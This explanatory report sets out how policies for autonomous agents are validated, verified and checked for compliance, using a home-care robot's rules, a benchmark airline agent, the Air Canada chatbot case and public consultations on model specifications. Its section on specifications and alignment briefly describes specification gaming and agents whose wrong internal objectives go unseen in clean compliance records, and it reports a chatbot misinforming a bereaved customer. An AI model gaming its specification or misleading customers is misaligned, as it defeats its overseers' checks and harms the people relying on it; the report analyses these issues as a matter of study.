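# Validation, verification and compliance of policies that govern autonomous agents

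## Norms, policies and agents: the basic notions

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that pursues a goal by choosing its own actions, with little human supervision. Whoever deploys an agent usually writes a policy that states what it must do, may do and must not do. For example, a hospital might write a policy for a robot that carries medicines, or an airline might write one for a chat agent that rebooks passengers. The policy can be wrong, and an agent can violate a correct policy, so the people responsible for the agent need ways to check for both problems.

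Validation, verification and compliance involve four things: norms, policies, designed interactions and actual interactions. In the airline example, passengers expect the airline not to charge them for a change they never agreed to, and that expectation is a norm. The policy expresses the norm as an instruction to the agent: describe the change to the customer and wait for a clear yes before changing the booking. Engineers then design the interactions between customer, agent and booking system, including the functions the agent can call and the order in which things should happen. The actual interactions include what the agent does in a real conversation with a customer. Validation compares the policy with the norms, verification compares the designed interactions with the policy, and compliance concerns whether the actual interactions follow the policy.

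### Norms and policies

De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, in *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, the report of a seminar that met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025, gloss norms as "standards of expected behaviour". A norm may be a law, an ethical principle, a rule of an organisation or a plain matter of manners. For Singh, in *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems*, the expectations are mutual and concern interactions; what a participant does in private, with no effect on anyone else, falls outside them. (A sociotechnical system is one made up of people and organisations as well as software and devices.)

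A stakeholder is anyone whose needs or norms the policy should reflect, not just the owner and the user. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give the example of a care robot with a camera. The camera raises a privacy question for the person in care and for any bystander.

The Dagstuhl report defines a policy as a piece of knowledge, written down explicitly in a "machine-processable" form, that an autonomous party uses to guide its decisions. People can read, dispute and amend the policy because it is explicit, and software can use it directly because it is machine-processable. Unlike a remote control, a policy leaves the decisions to the party it guides.

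De Vos and colleagues place policies between norms and technical mechanisms. Norms are often too general to execute. Even a statute, they note, uses natural language and refers to facts that a computer cannot readily represent. A mechanism, such as a password check or a scheduling algorithm, can be executed but need not record which norm it serves or when it should be overridden. A policy is concrete enough to direct an agent and close enough to the norm that a nurse or a lawyer can dispute it.

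The word "policy" has other uses, which cause confusion. In Singh's paper, a policy is a participant's own internal rule for deciding what to do, given the norms, and so an expression of its autonomy. For example, a researcher's policy might determine whether she lends out her ocean glider. In *SoK*, a set of slides on the same subject, Singh adds that such policies may fail to comply with the norms. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a function from situations to actions, often written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. It describes what the agent does, whether good or bad. In *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) report that researchers who work on the machine-readable Web use "policy" as an umbrella term for all sorts of constraints on a system. From here on, a policy is an explicit statement,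 in prose or in code, of what an agent must, may and must not do, meant to put norms into practice. An agent's private decision rule is part of its behaviour, which has to comply with the policy.

### Obligations, exceptions and deadlines

Policies consist largely of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. Logicians call these deontic notions, and in the standard treatment one of them is enough to define the other two. If O(p) means "p is obligatory", then p is forbidden when O(not p) holds and permitted when it does not. On this account, nobody can violate a permission, because it is only the absence of a prohibition.

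Policies in practice are often stricter. Singh's version of permission, which he calls authorisation, has a condition attached, and acting outside that condition is a violation. If the owner of an instrument authorises a colleague to use it between seven and nine in the evening, the colleague breaks a norm by switching it on at ten. Singh also separates permission from power, the ability to bring about a change that the institution will recognise. Software agents often have power without permission, like the system administrator in his example, who can admit new members by creating accounts but must not do so without approval from the membership department. If she does so anyway, the account exists and works, though the organisation may later revoke it and punish her.

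Most rules apply only in certain circumstances. Calinescu and colleagues write such rules in a small formal language built around the words "when", "then" and "unless". A rule begins with a trigger, an event such as an alarm going off, and can include a condition that must also hold. The response follows, usually with a deadline. Without a deadline, no finite record of an agent's conduct could show that it had failed to respond, because it might still respond later.

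The "unless" part is a defeater, a stated exception to the normal response. If the defeater specifies another response, the agent must carry out that one instead; otherwise, the rule does not apply on that occasion. When more than one of a rule's defeaters holds, the outermost takes precedence. A defeater can even turn an obligation into a prohibition, as in one of the care robot's rules.

### Preventing violations or responding to them

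Regimentation means designing a system so that nobody can violate a norm, as with a cash machine that will not pay out more than the daily limit. Under enforcement, people can violate the norm, but the authorities detect and penalise those who do, as with a speed limit backed by cameras and fines. Singh's slides call enforcement "regulation" and associate it with open systems, whose members also act outside the system's control, while regimentation fits closed ones. In his paper on norms, a scientific data network can use access control to block unauthorised access to its own instruments. It cannot stop a member from posting borrowed data on an outside website, so it prohibits this and backs the prohibition with a sanction such as expulsion.

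Regimentation seems safer where it is possible, but people get round technical barriers too. De Vos and colleagues mention smoke detectors installed to stop people smoking indoors. Some smokers put out their cigarettes, but others remove the detectors' batteries.

The choice also affects what the agent needs to understand. Kampik and colleagues distinguish norm-unaware agents, which rely on external components to keep them within the rules, from norm-aware agents, which can recognise a norm and decide whether to follow it by weighing their goals, the penalty and the chance of enforcement. An agent that can break the policy needs some understanding of it, whereas a regimented agent does not.

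### A care robot with three rules

The research project Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction (ALMI) built a prototype home-care robot. The prototype combined a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm made by PAL Robotics, with software for perception, speech recognition and planning. The intended user has mild cognitive and physical impairments and lives at home. Potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center in Barcelona helped choose two uses for the prototype. In one, the robot helps cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding the user of the next step. In the other, it calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

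Calinescu and colleagues use the robot as their running example and give it three sample rules, here in plain words.

| Rule | When | The robot must | Unless | In which case it must |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | the scheduled mealtime arrives | tell the user within 10 minutes | the user is occupied | remind the user later |
| R2 | the smoke alarm goes off | call emergency support within 2 minutes | (no exception) | |
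| R3 | it detects a person on the floor | call emergency support within 4 minutes | the person does not assent to the call | not call emergency support for 4 minutes |

In the formal language, R1 is written "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater". The capitalised names stand for events. The lower-case name, userOccupied, stands for a measure, something the robot can look up when it needs to. R1 does not specify how long the robot may put off the reminder.

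R3 shows how many decisions it takes to turn a norm into a policy. The norm behind its exception is respect for a person's autonomy, which no sensor can measure. Calinescu and colleagues used the person's assent as a proxy, tied it to the robot's ability to ask and to understand the answer, and chose a length for the ban (four minutes in their table of rules, three in their later discussion). Reasonable people could disagree about each of these decisions, and Calinescu and colleagues later find faults in both R2 and R3.

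### An airline agent with a prose policy

The second example is an airline's customer-service agent built on a language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. The airline exists only in a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to compare systems. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), from the software company Sierra, introduced the airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tidied it up and added a telephone company whose customers can use tools of their own, while the airline's customers can only talk.

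The airline's database holds 500 invented users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent can access it only through tools, which are functions that it calls by name. Six tools read from the database, for instance to search for a flight, and six write to it, for instance to book or cancel a flight. A policy of a few pages, in headings and bullet points, covers booking, changes, cancellation and compensation.

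The deontic notions are all there in ordinary English. Before changing a booking the agent must list the details and obtain an explicit yes. It must not offer compensation unless the customer asks. To an eligible customer who complains about a cancelled flight, it may offer a certificate worth $100 for each passenger. The rule on cancellation is more intricate. If anyone has already flown part of the trip, the agent has to pass the customer to a human colleague. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these holds:

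- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

Only part of the policy is regimented. If the agent tries to charge a card that is missing from the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But if it tries to cancel a ticket that meets none of the four conditions, the tool cancels it. The policy warns the agent that the "API does not check that cancellation rules are met" (the API is the interface through which the agent calls its tools). The agent has the power to cancel the ticket but not the permission, much like Singh's administrator.

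A second language model plays the customer, following a written scenario that the agent never sees. In one scenario, Sophia Silva wants to repeat a recent flight from Chicago to Philadelphia with a companion. She will spend up to $500, and will drop the companion if the price is higher. She insists on paying with a single travel certificate. Yao and colleagues tried to specify each customer's wishes so fully that only one final state of the database would be correct under the policy. A program can then score the conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking that the agent has told the customer the required facts. There are 50 such airline tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) sorts the benchmark's tasks into those in which the agent must refuse and those in which it must make the right change.

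The set-up is an imperfect stand-in for a real airline. The subtitle of *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones, and Barres and colleagues themselves report that the simulated customer in the original benchmark's online shop had an error rate of 40 per cent, with 12 per cent critical errors. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release contains more than 75 fixes to the airline and shop tasks, so results from different releases may not be comparable.

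This agent is hard to check because of how it receives its policy. Each conversation starts with a short instruction to be helpful and always follow the policy, followed by the full policy document. Apart from the few rules that the tools check, the airline's rules are implemented only through this text. In the care robot, by contrast, engineers tie each event in a rule to a sensor reading or a decision point in the control software, so it is possible in principle to trace what follows a smoke alarm. The robot's perception also relies on learned components, but its control program can be inspected.

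No line of the airline agent's code corresponds to the rule that basic economy flights cannot be modified. Whether the agent refuses a customer who pleads for a change depends on how the model processes that rule along with the rest of the conversation, which in turn depends on billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can yet predict the agent's answer by inspecting those numbers. The rule's wording may also leave the correct answer unclear, as *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found for a number of clauses in the airline's policy. In addition, the model picks its words partly at random. When Yao and colleagues ran the same task repeatedly with the same instructions and database, agents that had succeeded on one attempt often failed on another, so one correct conversation is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

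## Validation, verification and compliance told apart

The airline agent may give a wrong answer because the policy misstates what the airline owes its passengers, because the tools allow an action that the policy forbids, or because the agent behaves in a way that its engineers never designed. Under "Reasoning about correctness", De Vos and colleagues assign a check to each kind of failure. Validation checks whether a policy "represents stakeholder needs as evidenced in the applicable norms". Verification compares the designed interactions between agents with the policy, and compliance compares the actual interactions with it.

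The definitions can be stated more precisely in terms of runs. A run is one sequence of events and actions, such as the smoke alarm going off, a minute passing, and the robot calling emergency support. N is the set of runs that are acceptable under the norms, P the set that the policy allows, D the set that the design permits, and A the set that actually happen. If the robot calls three minutes after the alarm, the run is outside P, because rule R2 gives the robot two minutes. It may still be in N, since the fire brigade might accept three.

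These definitions support an argument that De Vos and colleagues do not spell out. The sign ⊆ means that every run in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

1. Every run that the policy allows is acceptable under the norms (P ⊆ N).
2. Every run that the design permits is one that the policy allows (D ⊆ P).
3. Every actual run is one that the design permits (A ⊆ D).
4. Therefore every actual run is acceptable under the norms (A ⊆ N).

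The argument is valid, and its two premises are a good way to divide the work. Nurses and lawyers can work on the first without reading code, and engineers can work on the second without settling any ethical question. Both groups can finish before anyone deploys the agent.

Compliance, the claim that A ⊆ P, follows from the second and third premises together, but an inspector can also check it directly by comparing recorded runs with the policy, without looking at the design. Customers and regulators, who seldom see the design, have to check it this way. But records cover only what has already happened, while a proof about D also covers runs that nobody has seen yet.

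### What the premises leave out

A policy can satisfy P ⊆ N and still make the agent useless. An airline's policy would do this if it made the chat agent pass every request to a human colleague. So validation must also look at what a policy rules out. In every situation, the policy should leave the agent at least one acceptable course of action, and the agent should still be able to meet the stakeholders' needs within the policy. The policy need not allow every acceptable run, because there are many acceptable ways to remind someone of lunch and a policy may reasonably settle on one.

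A policy can even forbid what the norms require. Rule R3 bars the care robot from calling for help when a person on the floor does not assent, and an unconscious person cannot assent. The first premise is false here, as it should be, because the policy allows a run in which the robot leaves an unconscious person without help. But when two rules conflict, the premise can be true despite the same kind of fault. If the smoke alarm goes off while R3 forbids a call, R2 requires one. No run obeys both rules, so P contains no run with that combination of events, and the premise is trivially true for that case.

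The second premise assumes that the design has a definite set of runs. The care robot's control program has such a set, but for an agent built on a language model, it is unclear what the design is. If it is the model plus its instructions, then D contains every reply the model could produce, however improbable, and some of those replies break the policy. Engineers can shrink D with a guard that blocks forbidden actions, but then they verify only the guard and its connections, not the model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very high confidence in a system requires a thorough understanding of its internal design and operation as well as testing, and they consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning. Without that understanding, nobody can write down D for the model or show that the model stays within it.

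None of the three definitions covers the third premise, that the built system matches its design, because each definition involves the policy. For example, a robot with a flawless control model may have a fall detector that misses a person behind the sofa. Calinescu and colleagues point to tools that automatically translate a verified model into code, which help the software match the model but don't improve the detector.

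*Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988), a teaching module from the Software Engineering Institute, reports Howden's view that there is no absolute proof of correctness, only proof that one description of a product is equivalent to another. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative guarantees based on a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. Such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, and someone has to observe the world itself to find out whether the model fits it.

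N may also not exist. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that stakeholders interpret the same value differently, and that values conflict, as when transparency reduces a user's privacy. Suppose the robot's user wants it to leave her alone after a minor fall, while her daughter wants it to call every time. Each has a set of acceptable runs, and the two sets share no run that includes a minor fall. Someone must decide whose set counts, or negotiate a third. Other norms are a matter of degree. A lunch reminder twelve minutes late is slightly worse than one ten minutes late, so any line between acceptable and unacceptable is partly arbitrary.

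*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects more radically that value alignment is weak because of closure, which means fixing values in a specification that then does not change. It argues that better technique will not remove this limit, but grants that closed specifications are useful safety measures for systems that serve as tools. The objection has little force against a policy on fare changes, which the airline can amend whenever it likes. It has more force against a care robot that must judge how much risk an ageing person may choose to take, because her wishes and condition will change after the engineers have finished.

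Some norms apply to many runs taken together. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) discusses an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which a lender's algorithm uses no criterion related to race, yet increasingly approves white applicants and rejects black ones. This pattern appears only across many decisions, so a list of individually acceptable runs cannot express a norm against it. Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of runs a hyperproperty, and checking one requires different methods from checking a single run.

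### Cases in which the checks disagree

Chopra and Singh also imagine a carmaker that listens to what passengers say in a driverless car and uses it to target advertisements. This violates none of the specified norms, but it conflicts with the passengers' interest in privacy. Specified norms in their paper are explicit rules that stakeholders have agreed on, so they correspond to a policy in this report. The table compares this case and the lender with variations on the care robot and the airline agent.

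| Case | Validation | Verification | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot obeys R3 and does not call for an unconscious person | fails | passes | passes |
| The robot's design makes it finish its current task before it reacts to a fall | not at issue | fails, because the call can come after R3's four minutes | passes until someone falls at a busy moment |
| The robot's design is sound, but a faulty phone line delays the call after a smoke alarm to three minutes | not at issue | passes | fails |
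| The airline's tools would cancel an ineligible ticket, but the agent refuses to do it | passes | fails | passes |
| The carmaker uses passengers' talk for advertising | fails | passes | passes |
| The lender's algorithm ignores race but disadvantages black applicants | fails | passes | passes |
| A malfunction makes the robot break R3 and call for an unconscious person | fails | passes | fails |

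In the last case, two faults cancel out and the person gets help, so a good outcome doesn't prove that the policy or the agent is sound. Whether an agent should ever break a bad rule on purpose is a separate question, known as justified deviation. The robot that finishes its task first keeps a clean compliance record despite its bad design, as long as nobody falls while it is fetching pasta.

The remedies differ too. In the first case, the people who wrote the rules have to rewrite R3, because engineering would not help. In the case of the faulty phone line, a technician has to repair the line, and rewriting R2 would only hide the fault.

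### The Air Canada chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided a small claim about a bereavement fare, a reduced price for people who travel because a close relative has died. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not consider such requests after travel was completed.

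Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 a representative of the airline admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

If the linked page is the policy, the reply was a failure of compliance. Anyone could establish this from screenshots of the chat and the page, without knowing how the software worked. The decision does not establish the cause, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have composed the reply despite correct instructions, or an employee may have written the 90-day answer into a script. In the second case, the chatbot worked as designed, but the design contradicted the page. One could also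 regard the script as the chatbot's own policy. The chatbot would then have complied with it, and the fault would be one of validation, since the script misstated a rule of the organisation.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal considered whether Air Canada had made a negligent misrepresentation, not whether an airline ought to grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that his reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, because the chatbot was part of the website and the airline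 was responsible for everything there.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why they should trust the page more than the chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the trip would have cost at the bereavement fare, which was in effect the refund the chatbot had promised. This came to $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

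The law on misleading statements, rather than the fare rule, decided the case. It requires a company to take reasonable care to tell its customers the truth. An audit that compared the chatbot with the fare rule would have caught the mistake, but an airline that validated the chatbot's policy only against its own fare rules would have overlooked the norm that cost it money.

### Boehm's two questions

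Software engineers used the terms "verification" and "validation" long before anyone applied them to agents' policies. The best-known definitions are Barry Boehm's. UC Irvine's lecture slides *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010) give verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

The slides' definitions, taken from Boehm's 1984 article, are less neat than the slogan. Verification checks whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements from the previous phase. Validation checks whether the finished software complies with the software requirements. By that definition, software could pass validation even if its requirements were wrong. Collofello gives much the same definitions and warns that the terminology is "often confusing and conflicting". The software standard from IEEE (2004), the engineers' professional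 body, is closer to the slogan because it distinguishes meeting the requirements of a development activity from being fit for the intended use.

Boehm's validation examines a finished product, whereas validation in the Dagstuhl sense examines a document and can be done before any product exists. The closest older practice is in Collofello's module, where engineers validate a description of requirements by building a prototype. Boehm's verification is also broader, because it includes checking a design against a specification and code against a design. It therefore covers the second premise and part of the third.

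Chopra and Singh's own division is closer to the Dagstuhl one. They consider under "design" whether the specified norms satisfy all stakeholders' values, which is validation. They consider under "enactment" whether the participants behaved as expected, which is compliance. Their remaining activity, "adaptation", is revising the norms in light of experience. They have no separate category for verification.

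### Specifications and alignment

Researchers in AI safety draw a similar threefold distinction. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) credits Ortega and Maini (2018) of DeepMind with separating the ideal specification (what the designer intended) from the design specification (what the designer implements). *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) restates the scheme in terms of objectives and includes its third member, the revealed objective, which best describes what happens. In the plainer terms of CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, these are the task the designer wants done, the proxy the designer specifies so that the system can learn it, and what the system does. For example, developers have used "predict the next word of a text" as a proxy for "give a sensible response".

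The gap between the ideal and design specifications resembles a failure of validation, and the gap between the design and revealed specifications resembles a failure of compliance. Despite its name, the design specification corresponds to the policy, P, not to the designed interactions, D, so the scheme has no counterpart to verification.

Another mismatch is that the design objective is typically a score that shapes the system during training, whereas the airline agent receives its policy as text at the start of each conversation. Different people wrote the agent's training objective and its policy, for different purposes. A model may have learned exactly what its developers trained it to do and still misapply the rule on basic economy tickets.

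Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They give the example of King Midas, whose wish was granted literally. In the terms used here, such behaviour passes compliance but fails validation. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new circumstances. DeepMind (2022) stresses that this can happen even after training with a correct specification.

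Outer and inner alignment are harder to match up with these terms. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) defines the outer problem as closing the gap between the objective used in training and the programmers' intended goal. If training produces a model that itself pursues an objective, the inner problem is closing the gap between that objective and the one used in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* redefines the inner gap as one between the design objective and the revealed objective, which places it in the system's behaviour rather than inside the system. The paper also acknowledges that there is no unique revealed objective, because under its definition a system's goals depend on the environment.

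A compliance check does not have this problem, because it compares what the agent did with the policy and does not attribute goals to the agent. For the same reason, a clean record is poor evidence of inner alignment. An agent with the wrong internal objective may follow its policy in every recorded run because the two have not yet conflicted, and an agent with no objective of its own can break the policy by misreading a date. Outer alignment also differs from validation, because its standard is what the programmers intended, while validation must also consider the wishes of the visitor who walks past the care robot's camera.

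### Conflicting names for the same checks

Calinescu and colleagues call the last stage of their process "verification of AI agent compliance". It is verification because a tool compares a model of the robot's design with the rules before deployment. They also call rules "validated" once the rules pass a series of formal checks. Some of those checks look only for contradictory or duplicate rules, and a rule set can pass them and still misstate the norms. Others test the rules against behaviours that stakeholders want the robot to avoid or to remain capable of, and these do count as validation.

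Usage varies even within the Dagstuhl report. De Vos and colleagues mention "compliance checks when onboarding new agents", which take place before the new agent has dealt with anyone in the system. Such a check is verification if the examiner inspects the agent's design, but compliance if the examiner puts the agent through trial conversations and inspects the transcripts, because those conversations took place, even if the customers were simulated.

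The term "runtime verification" is confusing in the opposite direction. The German research institute fortiss lists it beside testing and symbolic verification in a white paper on safe AI. The term usually refers to monitoring a running system and comparing events with a formal rule. This examines actual conduct, so it is a compliance check despite its name.

The timing of a check is therefore a poor guide to its type, and it is safer to ask which two things the check compares. An engineer who proves, a year after launch, that a redesigned booking tool can never cancel an ineligible ticket is still doing verification. She can also compare the same log with the policy to learn whether the agent complied, or with the design to learn whether the system works as its designers intended, which is the third premise of the argument.

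## Validation: whose norms count and how they become written rules

*τ-bench* can score the airline agent automatically because it specifies the correct final state of the database for every task. Policies have no such reference answer. If the airline wants to know whether its cancellation rules treat passengers fairly, it can still collect evidence, even though the passengers themselves disagree.

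Under De Vos and colleagues' definition, the applicable norms are the evidence of what stakeholders need. Documents are the obvious place to start looking for them, since many norms are already written down in laws, professional codes or a company's public promises, but most are too general to settle a particular rule. The airline can also show a draft to passengers and staff, though people often approve of a general rule and then object to its consequences. For example, someone who agrees that a robot should obey its user may change her mind when obeying means opening the curtains while a man is half-dressed.

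Judgements about particular cases are more revealing. An investigator describes a situation, asks people which of several responses they prefer, and then works out which one the policy would select. Matching choices across many cases support the policy, particularly if its writers had not seen those cases beforehand. People's reasons matter too, because two people can choose the same response for different reasons and disagree about the next case.

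### From principles to rules

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how stakeholders such as users, carers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers can together derive rules for an agent. Its example is a robot that helps a person get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition, a touch screen, control of the curtains and lights, and a line to a human support team.

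Townsend and colleagues begin by listing principles, starting with the seven duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not doing harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They deliberately leave the list unranked and add principles from law, codes of conduct and religious and cultural sources, including autonomy and privacy. A single norm can lead to different demands. For example, dignity may require a care robot to address the user as Doctor or Rabbi, keep her medical details confidential, let her make her own tea and help her put on religious vestments.

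A robot cannot act on a word like "autonomy", so the group looks for proxies, which are actionable stand-ins for a principle. Townsend and colleagues use two proxies for autonomy, the user's assent or consent and her instructions. They treat privacy as a question of who can see her undressed and who can see her data. Non-maleficence covers her physical and psychological health.

The engineers then list what the robot can sense and do, and the group links each proxy to the capabilities that affect it. This keeps the rules realistic, because a robot that cannot detect distress cannot follow a rule about it. The group may also ask for a new capability, or notice that an existing one causes trouble. For example, a camera used to detect motion reveals far more about a person than an infrared sensor does.

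The group drafts preliminary rules from the links. One rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to, which serves her autonomy. The group then asks what could go wrong and finds that the rule threatens her privacy if she is undressed. It adds a defeater under which the robot leaves the curtains closed in that case and explains why. The group examines the amended rule in the same way. Townsend and colleagues mark it as good for privacy and explainability but bad for autonomy and psychological health, since a user may become very upset when a robot refuses to obey her. So they add another defeater, under which the robot opens the curtains after all if she is highly distressed. The group stops when another round would add nothing useful. Townsend and colleagues don't believe anyone could list every exception.

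A group can follow these steps faithfully and still write a doubtful rule. The user's own privacy is at stake here, and people are usually free to give that up. She may have decided that daylight matters more to her, but the finished rule lets her have it only if she becomes distressed. Another rule in the paper has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user, except on the third floor or above. This overlooks the possibility of a tall building opposite. Anyone who lived in such a flat would notice the problem, which is a good reason to consult them. Townsend and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and the paper reports no test of the finished rules with users.

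### How autonomy became rule R3

Calinescu and colleagues derived their care robot's rules with the same method. The table shows how autonomy became the exception in R3, which forbids an emergency call when a person on the floor does not assent.

| Step | What represents autonomy | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The person's effective capacity to make decisions that matter to her life | |
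| Proxy | Her assent to this call | Wishes she expressed earlier, and whether she understands her situation |
| Capability | *humanAssents*, a yes-or-no value that depends on voice recognition | Gestures, slurred speech, and the difference between refusal and silence |
| Rule | No call for four minutes unless the value is "yes" | Any change of mind during those four minutes |

Choosing assent was sensible in one respect, because the robot's user has a mild cognitive impairment. In medicine, consent normally requires understanding the decision, while a person can assent without fully understanding it. But the choice also gives full weight to "leave me alone" from someone who is confused and has a broken hip.

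The next step loses more information because *humanAssents* has the same value for refusal and for silence, so R3 fails an unconscious person. Consistency checks, the subject of the next section, can expose this fault because the rules mention assent and emergency calls. They will not reveal on their own that the user's earlier wishes are missing, because no event or measure in the rules refers to them. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent is an ongoing process that may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot senses and decides in fractions of a second. If the user agreed on Monday that the robot should always call after a fall, R3 has nowhere to record that agreement.

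Townsend and colleagues accept that rules capture only some features of a concept such as privacy. The case for writing them anyway is that a robot that finds a person on the floor will do something, and without a rule its behaviour will depend on assumptions that nobody wrote down. A table like the one above lets a nurse point to the step she disagrees with.

### Public input to developers' policies

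A company whose language model serves people worldwide cannot meet all its stakeholders in person. In 2023, the AI developer Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI has since run a larger programme on its Model Spec, a public document that states how its models should behave.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked responses to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four responses to each and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a language model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty,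 fairness and objectivity, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves much open to interpretation and that a different model might rank the responses differently. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with the participants. In that case the figure would overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches the participants' preferences.

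OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, quotes one that OpenAI adopted. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group. Under the same condition, the new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, and it adds that the topic, politician or party makes no difference. OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that many participants supported. It declined to allow political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and it put off letting the models write erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

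The decision on tailored political content is easy to defend. Participants judged each prompt on its own, so someone who accepted one tailored leaflet was not necessarily accepting ten million. As with the lender's algorithm, the harm lies in the pattern. But a company with the power to overrule the public could also use it for bad reasons. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), staff from across the company approve the final changes and public feedback is one of several inputs, so the exercise is a consultation.

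In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons behind the rankings. The same participants had rated six ready-made criteria for each prompt, on a scale from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria remained. The researchers then tested whether the criteria captured what people wanted, using 140 of the prompts and 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Everyone ranked three responses, two of them newly written.

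The response that scored higher on the criteria won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This also held for the newcomers, who had not helped write the criteria. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the scores matched it on about 75 per cent of pairs. The gap is partly due to disagreement between people. If 65 people in 100 prefer response A, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice is wrong about the other 35. The criteria are therefore of some use in predicting what people prefer as a group, but less so for any one person.

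### Scoring responses and norms

The score in *CoVal* depends on how much people care about each criterion and how many of them rated it. If criterion *i* has a mean rating *m* and *n* people rated it, then a response that meets the criterion gains

*m* × *n*^(1/4).

The researchers add up these amounts and divide by the highest possible total. Suppose a question about universal basic income has three criteria, with ratings invented for this example. Sixteen people give "present both sides" a mean of 6, which is worth 6 × 2 = 12. One person adds "explain the history of the idea" and rates it 10, which is worth 10 × 1 = 10. Sixteen people give "imply that poor people are lazy" a mean of −7, which is worth −7 × 2 = −14. The highest possible total is 22. A response that only presents both sides scores 12/22, or 0.55. If it also explains the history but implies that poor people are lazy, it scores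 8/22, or 0.36.

Because of the fourth root, sixteen people count for only twice as much as one. In this example, one enthusiast carries almost as much weight as sixteen people with moderate views. One can defend this as protection for unusual opinions or criticize it for giving eccentrics too much influence, but either way the choice of formula is itself a decision about whose norms count.

Nieves Montes and Carles Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, score the norms themselves. They consider the runs that could take place under a set of norms *N* and ask how well each one turns out for a value *v*. A function *f* gives the final state of a run a number between −1 (as bad as possible for the value) and 1 (as good as possible). The alignment of the norms with the value is the expected result, which for *k* equally likely runs is

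Algn(*N*, *v*) = (1/*k*) × [*f*(final state of run 1) + … + *f*(final state of run *k*)].

In an example with ten equally likely falls, six people want help, two are unhurt and refuse it, and two are unconscious. For safety, a fall scores 1 if the person is unhurt or help is coming, and −1 otherwise. For autonomy, it scores 1 if the robot follows the person's expressed wish, −1 if it acts against that wish, and 0 if the person expressed none.

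| Rule | Safety | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| R3 as written | (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6 | 8/10 = 0.8 |
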